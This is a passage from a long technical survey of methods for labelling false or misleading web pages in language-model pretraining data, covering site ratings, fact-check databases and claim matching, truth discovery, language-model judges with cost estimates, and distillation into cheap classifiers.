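Even a perfect source rating describes a site's pages only on average. Suppose 30% of a disreputable site's 10,000 pages are false, and 1% of a respected site's million pages are false. Removing the disreputable site would delete 3,000 false pages and 7,000 acceptable ones, and leave the respected site's 10,000 false pages in the corpus. The rating would rank the two sites correctly, but as a label for false pages it would have a precision of 30% and a recall of 23%.

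Lin and colleagues acknowledge that quality probably varies within every site. They point out that low-rated sites often republish articles from better sources, such as the Associated Press. Removing duplicates could make this problem worse, because the only copy of an Associated Press story left in the corpus may be the one on a low-rated site. A filter that removes the site would then also remove the story.

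A high rating doesn't mean that every page on a site is accurate. Microsoft, which has offered NewsGuard's ratings in its browser, warns users that they apply to entire sites and not to individual articles. Its example is the *Seattle Times*, which has a perfect score but, like most newspapers, also publishes opinion pieces. NewsGuard checks factual statements in opinion pieces, but a site fails the first criterion only if serious falsehoods reach a significant level. A respected newspaper can therefore keep all its points after printing a false claim, and the crawl may still contain the original version of the article even if the paper later corrects it.

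A single score means very little for a forum or publishing platform. The seller of silver drops, a sincere believer and a doctor who warns against the drops could all post in the same discussion. NewsGuard doesn't score platforms that mainly host users' posts with little vetting. Lin and colleagues left YouTube, Medium, WordPress and Blogspot out of their analysis because these sites are not normally considered news sites. These exclusions are sensible, but they leave a developer with no source rating for a great deal of text. NewsGuard doesn't score satire sites either, but it labels them as satire, which is useful in itself.

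A site's reliability can change over time. A local newspaper may close and let its web address lapse, and a seller of bogus silver remedies may then buy the address for its reputation. Sites can also get better, and NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. A pretraining corpus can contain pages that crawlers collected from the same address years apart, so a rating from 2026 may be wrong for the older pages. To use ratings properly, a developer would need to know when each one applied.

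Eldifrawi and colleagues tested a method for rating websites that takes the dates of articles into account and can rate new sites that have no reputation. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. Without seeing the sites' names, Llama 3.3 compared each article with Google search results and marked it as factual, mixed or misleading. It also checked for propaganda, political bias and headlines that did not match the text. Each article then received a weight of 1/(*r* − *y* + 1), where *y* is the article's year and *r* is the year of the site's most recent article. An article from the site's latest year gets a weight of 1, and one from four years earlier gets 1/5.

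The weights can considerably change how misleading a site appears. If the lapsed newspaper had ten accurate articles from 2022 and four misleading ones from 2026, the misleading share would be 4 in 14, or 29%, without weights. With weights, the accurate articles count for 2 and the misleading ones for 4, so the share rises to 4 in 6, or 67%.

In the experiment, a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no rules) used these shares to predict each site's factual rating. It misclassified nine sites without the weights and four with them, so the increase in accuracy from 90% to 95% reflects a difference of only five sites. Thirty of the sites appeared after the model's release, so the model could not have learned their reputations in training.

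This avoids the models' reliance on reputation, but it gives up the main advantage of source ratings, that nobody has to assess individual pages. The same is true of methods that score a site by checking facts extracted from its pages. A developer who has already checked the articles could label them directly.

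## Can the claims in a page be checked against fact-checks and other pages?

A labeler can check the claims on a page by looking them up in a database of published fact-checks or by comparing them with claims about the same thing on other pages. Both methods are attractive for a corpus of billions of pages because neither requires anyone to do new research.

### How fact-checks become a database

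A fact-check is an article in which a journalist investigates someone else's claim and gives a verdict. ClaimReview is a tagging system that lets computers read these articles. According to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), Google and the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, created it in 2015. Publishers tag an article by adding a block of code to it, and a public collection called the Data Commons feed gathers the tagged articles.

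A record for the silver-drops claim would contain the words "silver drops cure diabetes", the address of the page the claim appeared on, the verdict "false", the name of the fact-checking organisation and a date. If the seller's page is in the corpus, a labeler can find it by its address. Other pages that repeat the claim have different addresses and often different wording, so the labeler has to find them by recognising the claim.

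### Matching a page to a checked claim

Researchers call this task claim matching, and it usually has two steps. The system first converts the text and every checked claim into embeddings and retrieves the claims whose embeddings are most similar to the text's. For a page about silver drops, the results might include "silver cures COVID-19" and "cinnamon cures diabetes" as well as the claim that matches the page. A language model then judges which of these claims are relevant. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) describes a version in which the model labels each pair of text and claim as entailment (the text implies the claim), contradiction or neutral.

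Retrieving fact-checked claims that match a post works well. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 31 teams matched social media posts to such claims. For each post, a system returned ten claims and succeeded if at least one was a known match. When post and claim were in the same language, the best system succeeded for 96.0% of posts, averaged over ten languages. It succeeded for 91.6% of the English posts, which it had to match against 145,287 claims. When the languages could differ, the best result was 85.9%. An older method that ranks claims by the words they share with the post scored 81.2% when the languages were the same and 60.3% when they could differ.

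These figures do not measure how often a system would label an unrelated page. Every post in the test had a known match, but most web pages have none. A retrieval system would still return ten claims for a page about pruning roses, for example, and the judging step would have to reject all ten. The competition did not measure how reliably it does so. If one page in 1,000 repeats a checked claim, and the full system finds 95% of those pages but wrongly matches 1% of the others, only about 9% of its matches would be right.

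About 15% of the links between posts and claims in the test data depend on an image or video, so text alone cannot establish them. When researchers inspected the claims retrieved for 87 posts, they also found many correct matches missing from the data, so some retrieved claims counted as errors may be correct.

Even people can find it hard to decide whether two texts make the same claim. One German post in the data argues that, because of an "occupier statute", people who vote are accepting foreign rule. A fact-checker linked it to the claim "Germany is an occupied country", which the post assumes but never quite states. A strict entailment test might reject this match, but loosening the test would let in more wrong matches elsewhere.

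Web pages are harder to check than posts because they are longer and make many claims. The system first has to split each page into claims, and every additional claim is another chance of a false match. Checking more claims also takes more computation. Judging ten candidate matches for just one claim in each of the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 web pool would require 97 billion judgments from a language model.

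### How many claims have fact-checkers covered?

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 251,326 unique claims from ClaimReview records up to August 2025 for *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. That is about one claim for every 39,000 documents in the Olmo 3 pool. One fact-check can apply to many documents, since the same claims recur across platforms and languages (Panchendrarajan, Míguez and Zubiaga, 2025, *MultiClaimNet*). But a page about an obscure remedy is unlikely to match any fact-check.

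Guo and colleagues analysed 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had checked between January 2019 and April 2024. The claims were in 51 languages, but more than half were in English (31.6%), Arabic (13.7%) or Spanish (10.6%). Nearly 30% were about politics and government, 17.3% about health and medicine, and 12.6% about international relations and conflict. Health claims surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, and political claims peaked around major elections. About 30% of the claims came from social media, so the original posts may not be in a web crawl.

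Usually only one organisation has fact-checked a given claim, so a labeler can rarely compare its verdict with another's. *FACTors* (2025), a dataset of 118,112 fact-checks, covers 113,762 unique claims. Only 2,977 of those claims (2.6%) were investigated by more than one organisation.

The number of fact-checking projects is falling slowly. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in June 2026, working in 70 languages, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. *The Washington Post* abandoned its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years. In a survey of more than 100 fact-checkers, three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis.

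### Changes at Google and Meta since 2025

Google used to show a fact-check's claim and verdict directly in its search results. In June 2025, it announced that it would phase this out, along with six other features that it described as not commonly used (Google, 2025). The change does not affect how pages rank or how others use the ClaimReview markup. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation that had helped publishers adopt ClaimReview, writes in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that its fact-checks now look like any other search result.

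Developers can still get the data through a fact-check search service, which Google continues to document in *Fact Check Tools API*. The existing records remain useful, but there may be fewer new ones because publishers have less reason to add the code when Google no longer displays the result.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid fact-checking organisations to review posts. It ended this programme in the United States in 2025 but has kept it elsewhere, with more than 80 media outlets and over 26 languages, according to Boursorama's *Que sont les "notes de la communauté"*. The programme also supplied data for claim matching, though it no longer does so in the United States. When a user opened a flagged post, Facebook and Instagram showed a warning with a link to the relevant fact-check, and Peng and colleagues used those links to pair posts with claims.

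In its place, Meta introduced Community Notes, short comments that volunteers write to add context to a post. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, explains that a note appears only if contributors who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. The company is testing the system in 16 Latin American countries and plans to end fact-checking there too if the tests go well.

Notes are a poor substitute for fact-checks as a source of labels. A note can hold up to 500 characters of background and must link to a source, but it has no standard verdict, so a labeler would have to work out whether its writer disputes the post or only adds to it. Requiring agreement protects against one-sided notes but tends to leave polarising claims without any. Advertisements and anything outside Meta's platforms are ineligible, so the silver-drop seller's product page could never get a note.

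The two systems also cover different posts. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* examined Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% on X, which has run a similar system for longer. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that it now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checking programme labeled. A year earlier, Meta had published far fewer notes. Contributors had written 15,000, of which Meta had published about 6%, or roughly 900, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*.

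### What a missing or matching fact-check means

Fact-checkers rated more than 75% of the claims in Guo and colleagues' collection false or misleading. The share among all public claims may differ, because fact-checkers have limited time and spend it on claims that are prominent and doubtful. They seldom check that Paris is in France or investigate a remedy that hardly anyone has heard of.

A page with no match is therefore unlabeled, and a developer who treated such pages as reliable would approve most of the false text on the web. Because of the same selection, a classifier trained to separate pages that match a false claim from all other pages could do well by recognising topics such as elections and vaccines. That would be the same kind of shortcut as relying on the word "(Reuters)" in the ISOT news corpus.

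A match alone also doesn't show that a page endorses the claim, so the labeler still has to establish which matching pages do. All six documents about silver drops would match the checked claim, though only two of them assert it. The fact-check itself would match too, because it repeats the claim.

### Comparing pages with one another

Other web pages cover far more subjects than fact-checkers do. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) used such pages to estimate the accuracy of websites. They reasoned that a source is accurate if its facts are correct, and that a fact is probably correct if accurate sources state it. Because each judgment depends on the other, they estimated both together, an approach known as truth discovery.

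Programs called extractors first turn sentences into triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (silver, atomic number, 47). The subject and predicate pose a question, and the object answers it. The method assumes that each question has one correct answer and *n* wrong ones. A site with accuracy *A* gives the correct answer with probability *A*, and each particular wrong answer with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Dividing one by the other gives the weight of the site's support for an answer:

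weight = *nA* / (1 − *A*)

To score an answer, the method multiplies the weights of all the sites that give it. An answer that no site gives scores 1. Then:

probability of an answer = its score / total score of all *n* + 1 possible answers

Finally, the method replaces each site's accuracy with the average probability of the answers it gives, and repeats the calculation with the new accuracies until the numbers settle. (Dong and colleagues add logarithms of the weights, which comes to the same thing.)

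Suppose three sites give facts about silver. Each starts with an accuracy of 0.8, and each question has ten possible wrong answers.

| Site | Atomic number | Melting point | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 47 | 962 °C | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| School website | 47 | Not given | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Silver-drop seller | 74 | 926 °C | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Each site's weight is 10 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 40. Two sites give the atomic number as 47, so that answer scores 40 × 40 = 1,600, while 74 scores 40 and the nine other possible answers score 1 each. The probability of 47 is 1,600/1,649, or 97%, and that of 74 is 2%. For the melting point, one site gives each of the two answers, so each has a probability of 40/89, or 45%.

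Averaging these probabilities gives each site's new accuracy. In the next round, the encyclopedia's weight is 24.5 and the seller's is 3.1. The probability that silver melts at 962 °C rises to 24.5/(24.5 + 3.1 + 9), or 67%, and the probability of the seller's figure falls to 8%. No third site mentioned the melting point, and the seller's figure became less probable because the seller got the atomic number wrong.

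### Separating the page's errors from the extractor's

Extractors make mistakes too, and the group's earlier work had found that these were far more common than errors on the pages themselves. In one of the paper's examples, five extractors look for Barack Obama's nationality on eight pages. Four pages state "USA", two state "Kenya" and two don't mention it, but the extractors make so many mistakes that they return "USA" and "Kenya" 12 times each.

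Dong and colleagues therefore added an estimate of whether a page really states a given triple. Let *R* be the probability that an extractor reports a triple that is on the page, and *Q* the probability that it reports one that is not. Each extractor that reports the triple adds ln(*R*/*Q*) to a total *s*, and each one that doesn't adds ln((1 − *R*)/(1 − *Q*)), which is usually negative. If the page was equally likely beforehand to state the triple or not, the probability that it does is 1/(1 + e^−*s*).

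On one of the pages that say "Kenya", a weak extractor finds "USA", which adds only 0.4 to the total. The other four extractors do not find "USA", which subtracts 9.8 because two of them find 99% of the triples on a page. The total is −9.4, so the probability that the page says "USA" is below 0.01%.

The method weights each answer by this probability when it updates a site's accuracy score, so a misreading hardly changes the score. If we exclude the extraction errors and assume an accuracy of 0.6 for every page, the probability of "USA" is 99.5%.

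### Results on 2.8 billion facts

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion triples from more than two billion pages. It produced trust scores for the 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites from which it had probably extracted at least five triples correctly. That is 160 times as many sites as NewsGuard covers, but less than 6% of the pages in the dataset. The extractors found only one triple on each of more than a billion pages. The method can pool a page that has too few triples with others on its site, but the resulting score is closer to a source rating.

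To test the scores, the researchers took 100 random sites that had scored above 0.9 and examined ten triples from each. They counted a site as trustworthy if at least nine of the triples were correct, properly extracted and relevant to the site's subject, and the facts were not trivial. Eighty-five sites passed. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial. For example, the triples from one site about Hindi films mainly stated that the films are in Hindi. PageRank measures a page's importance from the links to it, and only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. The method had therefore found accurate sites that few others linked to, a kind that expert raters tend to miss.

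A developer who wants to remove false text also needs to know how well low scores identify it, and there is little evidence on this. The researchers looked at 15 popular gossip sites, not a random sample of low-scoring sites. All 15 ranked in the bottom half, which is weak evidence because half of all sites rank there.

The results also depended on outside knowledge. One version of the basic model gave every site the same starting accuracy, while another set each site's starting accuracy by comparing its triples with Freebase, a large database of facts. The first version scored 0.44 and the second 0.69, on a scale where 1 means that the method ranks every true triple above every false one. Freebase also supplied many of the test answers, which may have inflated the second score. Even so, agreement between pages was much less informative without a trusted reference.

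A high score covers only the facts that extractors can capture. Dong and colleagues' extractors used a fixed list of predicates, such as nationality and date of birth, which many claims do not fit. If the silver-drop seller corrected the atomic number and melting point, the shop could get a high score while still promising to cure diabetes. Newer annotators, such as those in *Co-LMLM*, can mark factual claims in ordinary prose across a whole corpus without a fixed list, but a labeler would still have to solve the claim-matching problem of recognising when two differently worded sentences answer the same question.

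### Copied errors

Multiplying the weights is valid only if sites make their mistakes independently. Suppose three more sites copy the wrong atomic number from the silver-drop seller. With every site at the starting accuracy of 0.8, four sites now support 74, which scores 40⁴, or 2.56 million, against 1,600 for 47. The probability of 74 is therefore 99.9%. The update then raises the copiers' accuracy to almost 1. The seller's accuracy falls to 0.72, because its melting point is still in doubt, and the encyclopedia's falls to 0.23. In the next round, the seller's melting point therefore scores higher too, so the copied error affects the answer to a second question.

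Copy detection relies on shared mistakes, because accurate sites will often agree on the correct answer without copying. Two independent sites with an accuracy of 0.8 will both give the correct answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time. If one site instead copies 80% of its answers from the other, those figures rise to 77% and 16%. Copying therefore makes a shared correct answer 1.2 times as likely and a shared error 40 times as likely. Three shared errors make copying look very probable.

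The method can then count only the part of a copier's support that is likely to be independent. If each of the three copiers counts as a fifth of a site, the answer 74 has support from 1.6 sites instead of four. Its score falls to about 366, and the probability of 47 rises back to 81%.

Dong and colleagues left copy detection out of their model because in 2015 nobody had scaled it to billions of sources. Comparing every pair among 5.6 million sites would take about 16 trillion comparisons. Removing duplicates from a corpus handles part of the problem with little computation, since it reduces verbatim copies to a single document. But it leaves paraphrases in place, and a language model can now write hundreds of them.

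A deeper problem is that the method uses site counts to determine which shared claims are mistakes. If a false belief is common enough, the sites that repeat it look accurate, and their agreement looks like agreement on the truth. This is especially a problem for pretraining data, because the falsehoods a model is most likely to absorb are the ones that many pages repeat, such as the seven years of bad luck from a broken mirror. Counting sites is also most likely to mark these falsehoods as true.

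Trusted sources can break this circularity, as Freebase did for Dong and colleagues. More recent systems retrieve evidence for each claim instead of counting claims across the whole web. Eldifrawi and colleagues compared articles with search results. RealTiCheck, described in Homeland Security News Wire's *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers*, has a language model search only news organisations the user has chosen. Someone still has to decide which organisations to trust, so source ratings are still needed to select the evidence.

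## How well do language models judge whether a document is true?

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to assess a text against written criteria. It can assess claims that no fact-checker has investigated and that few other pages mention. In closed-book judging, the model receives only the text and relies on what it learned in training. In evidence-based judging, a system splits the text into claims, searches for evidence on each, prompts the model for a verdict on each, and combines the verdicts into a label.

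Closed-book judging needs only one prompt per page. The developer can ask for an overall verdict or for a count of false claims, as Meng and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Flash. But the answer comes without a source, so nobody can trace why the model gave it.

### From four claims to one label

Suppose a shop's page reads: "Silver is an element with atomic number 47. Doctors use it in dressings for burns. Our family has sold silver drops since 1987. They cure diabetes, so order a bottle today."

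The system first extracts the claims. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), each claim should be checkable and make sense on its own, so "They cure diabetes" becomes "Silver drops cure diabetes", and the owners' name replaces "our family". The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) leaves out advice, so it would exclude "order a bottle today". It also keeps words such as "not" in the core of a claim, so that a denial does not turn into its opposite.

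Next, the system searches for evidence and shows the judge what it finds. The prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tells the judge to use only that evidence and no outside knowledge. The verdicts might be:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Silver has atomic number 47 | Supported |
| Doctors use silver in dressings for burns | Supported |
| The family has sold silver drops since 1987 | Not enough information |
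| Silver drops cure diabetes | Refuted |

The page's label now depends on how the developer combines them.

| Rule | Result for this page | Label |
|---|---|---|
| False if any claim is refuted | One is | False |
| False if most claims are refuted | 1 of 4 | Not false |
| Reliable if at least 60% of the decided claims are supported | 2 of 3, or 67% | Reliable |
| Reliable only if every claim is supported | 2 of 4 | Not reliable |
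| Same verdict as the page's main claim | Refuted | False |

Rules based on shares are easy to defeat, because the seller can add true facts about silver until the false claim barely affects the share. The share also depends on how finely the system splits the text, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. If the system split the first sentence into "silver is an element" and "its atomic number is 47", the supported share of decided claims would rise from 67% to 75%.

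Labeling a page false if any one claim is refuted has the opposite weakness. If the judge wrongly refutes 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, this rule would flag 19% of accurate pages with four claims and 64% of those with 20. Judging a page by its main claim avoids both problems and suits sales pages well, but the model has to identify that claim, and an encyclopedia article may not have one.

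### Political claims with and without curated evidence

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' fact-checking improves when they are given evidence. They collected 24,611 claims that PolitiFact had graded between 2007 and October 2024, and asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to reproduce the grades. Standard models judged 12,275 of the claims. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and models with web search judged a subset of 6,137 because they cost more to run. The models could choose any of PolitiFact's six grades or answer "not enough information".

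In the basic condition, a model received only the claim and the name of whoever made it, and models with web search could also look for evidence. In the curated condition, it also received the most similar summaries from a database of 24,451 PolitiFact articles. The table shows results for the 6,137 claims, with six summaries in the curated condition. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six grades, and random guessing would score about 0.16.

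| Models | Basic condition | With curated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nine standard models | 0.14–0.32 | 0.38–0.90 |
| Four reasoning models | 0.27–0.38 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Two Gemini models with web search | 0.25–0.27 | 0.87–0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The summaries helped so much largely because they contained the answers. Each one stated PolitiFact's verdict, and 98% of the time the six summaries included the one about the claim being tested. A model could therefore score well by finding that summary and copying the verdict. Web search gave some models the same opportunity. Without curated summaries, GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim in 46% of its answers.

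DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. Their results fit that conclusion but do not test whether a model can reach a verdict from raw evidence, which a labeler would have to do for any page whose claims nobody has checked.

The low scores in the basic condition may also understate how well the models would label web text, because PolitiFact's scale requires fine distinctions. Even with search and summaries, GPT-4o labeled only 64% of the "pants on fire" claims correctly, but it probably labeled most of the others "false", an error that would not matter to a developer who only wants to find false claims.

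### The strongest results of 2026

Models do better when they only have to choose between true and false. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) turned Community Notes from X into standalone claims about politics and finance in five languages, and tested ten models on 3,578 of them. Grok-4.3 with web search had the highest macro F1, 0.84. Without search, it scored 0.72 if it reasoned first and 0.54 if it answered directly. Search also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.68 to 0.78. A human audit confirmed about 90% of the benchmark's labels, so even a perfect judge might not score much above 0.9.

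In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used six benchmarks that include political, scientific, statistical, climate and health claims. They also trained a judge, OpenFC, a small model that searches the web, opens pages and decides when it has enough evidence. They trained it on other claims from three of the benchmarks, so the table shows average accuracy on those three separately.

| Model | Three benchmarks used to train OpenFC | Three other benchmarks | All six |
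|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, closed-book | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, closed-book | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, closed-book | 59% | 54% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 74% | 56% | 65% |
| OpenFC with web search | 84% | 57% | 70% |

OpenFC has the highest average score, but its lead comes almost entirely from benchmarks with the kinds of claims it was trained on. On the other three benchmarks, it matched GPT-5.4 with search, and neither scored much higher than GPT-5.4 without search.

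The most encouraging result is on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 53% to 77%, although some of the gain may again come from finding the published fact-check. Wang and colleagues blocked OpenFC from using fact-checking sites, and it still reached 75%. This suggests that search can also help with claims that nobody has checked.

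Good evidence can help a labeler judge claims, but poor search results can make it less accurate than having no search at all. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 AVeriTeC claims under three conditions. The model judged 51 correctly from memory, 55 with evidence that human annotators had selected, and only 24 with the results of a simple keyword search. Some of those errors may have been sensible abstentions, because the benchmark counts "not enough information" as wrong when better evidence would have settled the claim.

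A model with high recall can also produce many false positives. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored PolitiFact claims for how misleading they were. At the chosen cut-off, it flagged 91% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, but also 34% of those rated true or mostly true. It would probably flag a smaller share of true claims in ordinary web text, because fact-checkers tend to select true claims that sound doubtful. The models in these tests are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which probably know more.

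### Where the errors come from

A model has no information about events after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A model from 2025 might label a correct report of the 2026 election results false. Search can supply the missing information, and it helped so much on CommunityFact partly because the claims there are recent.

Mistakes about obscure facts are harder to fix. A search for when the family started selling silver drops may find only the family's own website. Other facts are public but buried in data. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on claims that can require combining millions of records from several tables. More than half of the models were less than 55% accurate.

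Common misconceptions cause a different kind of error, because the training data contains plenty of text on the subject, much of it wrong. Current models can probably recognize famous myths easily, since so many pages debunk them. They are more likely to accept a wrong date that hundreds of sites have copied and nobody has corrected.

The tone of a page may also affect the verdict. A model that reads the whole sales page may give some weight to phrases such as "clinically proven". Conversely, Loru and colleagues found that heated political language seemed to lower models' ratings of news outlets. Splitting the page into plain claims removes most of the tone. The main benchmarks already use short, separate claims, so they give little idea of how much tone affects verdicts on whole pages.

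Search can introduce errors of its own because the evidence comes from the same web as the page being judged. A query about silver and diabetes may return pages from other sellers of silver. On a benchmark of health claims, search lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 61% to 56%, though Wang and colleagues do not establish whether unreliable pages caused the drop.

### The circularity objection

One objection to using language models as judges at all is that they learned from the web and may have picked up its misconceptions. If a judge then labels the next model's training data, it can pass those misconceptions on.

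A judge's errors do more harm when they match common misconceptions than when they are random. Suppose 100 pages discuss a question, and 60 of them repeat a misconception while 40 get it right. If the judge has learned the misconception and the developer removes every page it marks as false, the 40 correct pages disappear. The next model is then trained on only the wrong answer, and may later serve as a judge. Removing pages at random would have left the proportions roughly unchanged.

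In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models graded other models' answers. The judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider. Judges should similarly accept web pages that repeat their mistakes, and language models are writing a growing number of web pages.

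Despite this objection, an imperfect judge could still improve a corpus overall, because when it is right, the same filter removes the 60 wrong pages and keeps the 40 correct ones. It could also make the corpus worse on particular questions, and a developer would need to find out which ones.

### Four possible remedies

Retrieved evidence can correct a model's errors, but only if it comes from better sources than the model learned from. Singh and colleagues tested this by giving models the links that Community Notes writers had cited. Macro F1 rose by about 0.02 for Grok-4.3 and 0.015 for GPT-5-nano, and did not change significantly for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even reference works contain errors. For example, *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) found facts in the English Wikipedia that contradict one another.

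The judge can also misread good evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, nearly all the evidence it needed for 293 claims. The model was 65% to 81% accurate across three benchmarks. In one case, it reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day, then entered "supported" as its verdict. When the system had to search full document collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

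**Several judges.** A developer can ask several models and take a majority vote, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

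At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The nine-model panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was not meaningfully better than its best member at judging how two sentences relate, a skill also used to check claims against evidence. Extra judges can catch one model's mistakes, but they do little to correct a misconception that all of them learned from the same web.

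A judge that abstains when unsure, by answering "not enough information", leaves a page unlabeled instead of mislabeling it. Current models do this unreliably. DeVerna and colleagues found that models often gave a verdict when the relevant summary was missing. Pavlíček and colleagues found that their system abstained on 33 claims despite having complete evidence, in 15 cases because of the judge and in 18 because an automatic consistency check overruled it. Abstention is also least useful against misconceptions, because a model may be as confident about a falsehood that appears often in its training data as it is about a fact.

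**Human audit.** People can check a sample of the labels against trusted sources. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. Of the four remedies, only this one measures the problem directly. The annotators for *MUCH* got through 350 claims an hour. At that rate, checking 1,000 pages with 20 claims each would take about 57 hours, though claims that need research would take much longer.

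A random sample will miss most individual misconceptions. If one appears on one page in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 pages has only a 1% chance of including it. Auditors would do better to choose topics where errors are likely or harmful, such as medicine, and compare the judge's answers with specialist sources. If the judge does poorly on a topic, they can correct the labels or stop using the judge there.

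### What each design costs

The estimates below are for a 1,000-word page with 20 checkable claims. The page has about 1,300 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The estimates assume a cheap model priced at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, and searches that cost one cent each. That search price is at the low end of the "tens of USD" per 1,000 sources that Singh and colleagues mention.

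| Design | Work per page | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | One model call: 1,600 tokens in, 100 out | $0.0002 |
| Evidence-based, one search per claim | 21 model calls: 88,000 tokens in, 6,600 out; 20 searches | $0.21 |
| Evidence-based, with an agent that decides when to stop | About 200 model calls: 1 million tokens in, 40,000 out; 134 searches | $1.46 |

The middle row allows 4,000 tokens of evidence per claim, roughly the limit that Pavlíček and colleagues set. The last row uses OpenFC's average of 6.7 searches per claim and leaves out the cost of opening pages. With a model 50 times as expensive, closed-book judging would cost about one cent per page, and the design in the middle row would cost about 77 cents.

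Judging all 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 web pool closed-book would cost about $2 million at the cheap model's prices. Adding one search per claim would bring the total to about $2 billion, most of it for search. A developer with its own search index would pay about $110 million for model use, plus the cost of running the index.

Some systems save money by searching less. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes one that labels a claim without searching for evidence if the model's confidence exceeds 0.995. This brings back the circularity problem for those claims, which may include misconceptions. The alternative is to search for every claim but label fewer pages. Labeling a sample of one million pages would cost about $210,000 with one search per claim.

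## Can those judgments be copied into a classifier cheap enough for the whole web?

A developer who has paid for a million labeled pages can use them to train a much cheaper labeler. In this method, called distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce a large teacher model's labels, then labels the rest of the corpus, as in *CORTEX*. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Hojel, Pust and colleagues at the company Essential AI used a student with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to label 23.6 billion web documents. The job took about 90,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one of the processors that run language models).

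### From written criteria to 23.6 billion labels

The developers first define the labels. Essential AI chose 12 categories, including subject, type of page, educational level and technical correctness. Technical correctness has five levels, from pages with errors serious enough to undermine them to pages with formal proofs and precise calculations. This scale mixes truth with rigor, so an accurate soup recipe would not reach the top level. Definitions can get long. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) uses about 8,000 words to define 18 properties of a document, with examples and rules for borderline cases.

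Next, the teacher labels a sample. Essential AI compared three open models and chose Qwen2.5-32B as the teacher over DeepSeek-V3, which agreed better with the reference models but was less than half as fast. The teacher labeled 104.6 million documents at about 1.4 per second on each GPU, which works out to at least 21,000 GPU-hours. Labeling all 23.6 billion documents this way would have taken at least 4.7 million GPU-hours.

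The student then trains on documents paired with the teacher's labels. Each training step adjusts the student's parameters to make those labels more probable. Before training, the student agreed with the reference models no better than chance. Essential AI trained it on 82 billion tokens, but a version trained on 12 billion, or roughly 12 million documents, did equally well.

The developers also have to decide which outputs lead to a page being kept or removed. If the student produces a score, they have to choose a threshold. Hojel and colleagues, for example, trained fastText, a very simple classifier that works from words and short phrases, to find mathematics, and tested it on pages from 42 mathematics websites. At a threshold of 0.5, it found 74.6% of those pages and kept 3.8% of the whole crawl. At a threshold of 0.1, it found 98.5% of them but kept 47.9% of the crawl, nearly all of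 it not mathematics.

Finally, the student labels every document. Essential AI ran its student on 512 GPUs for about a week. To save time, it gave the student only the beginning, the end and a random part of the middle of any document longer than 30,000 characters, so a false claim elsewhere in the document could not affect the label.

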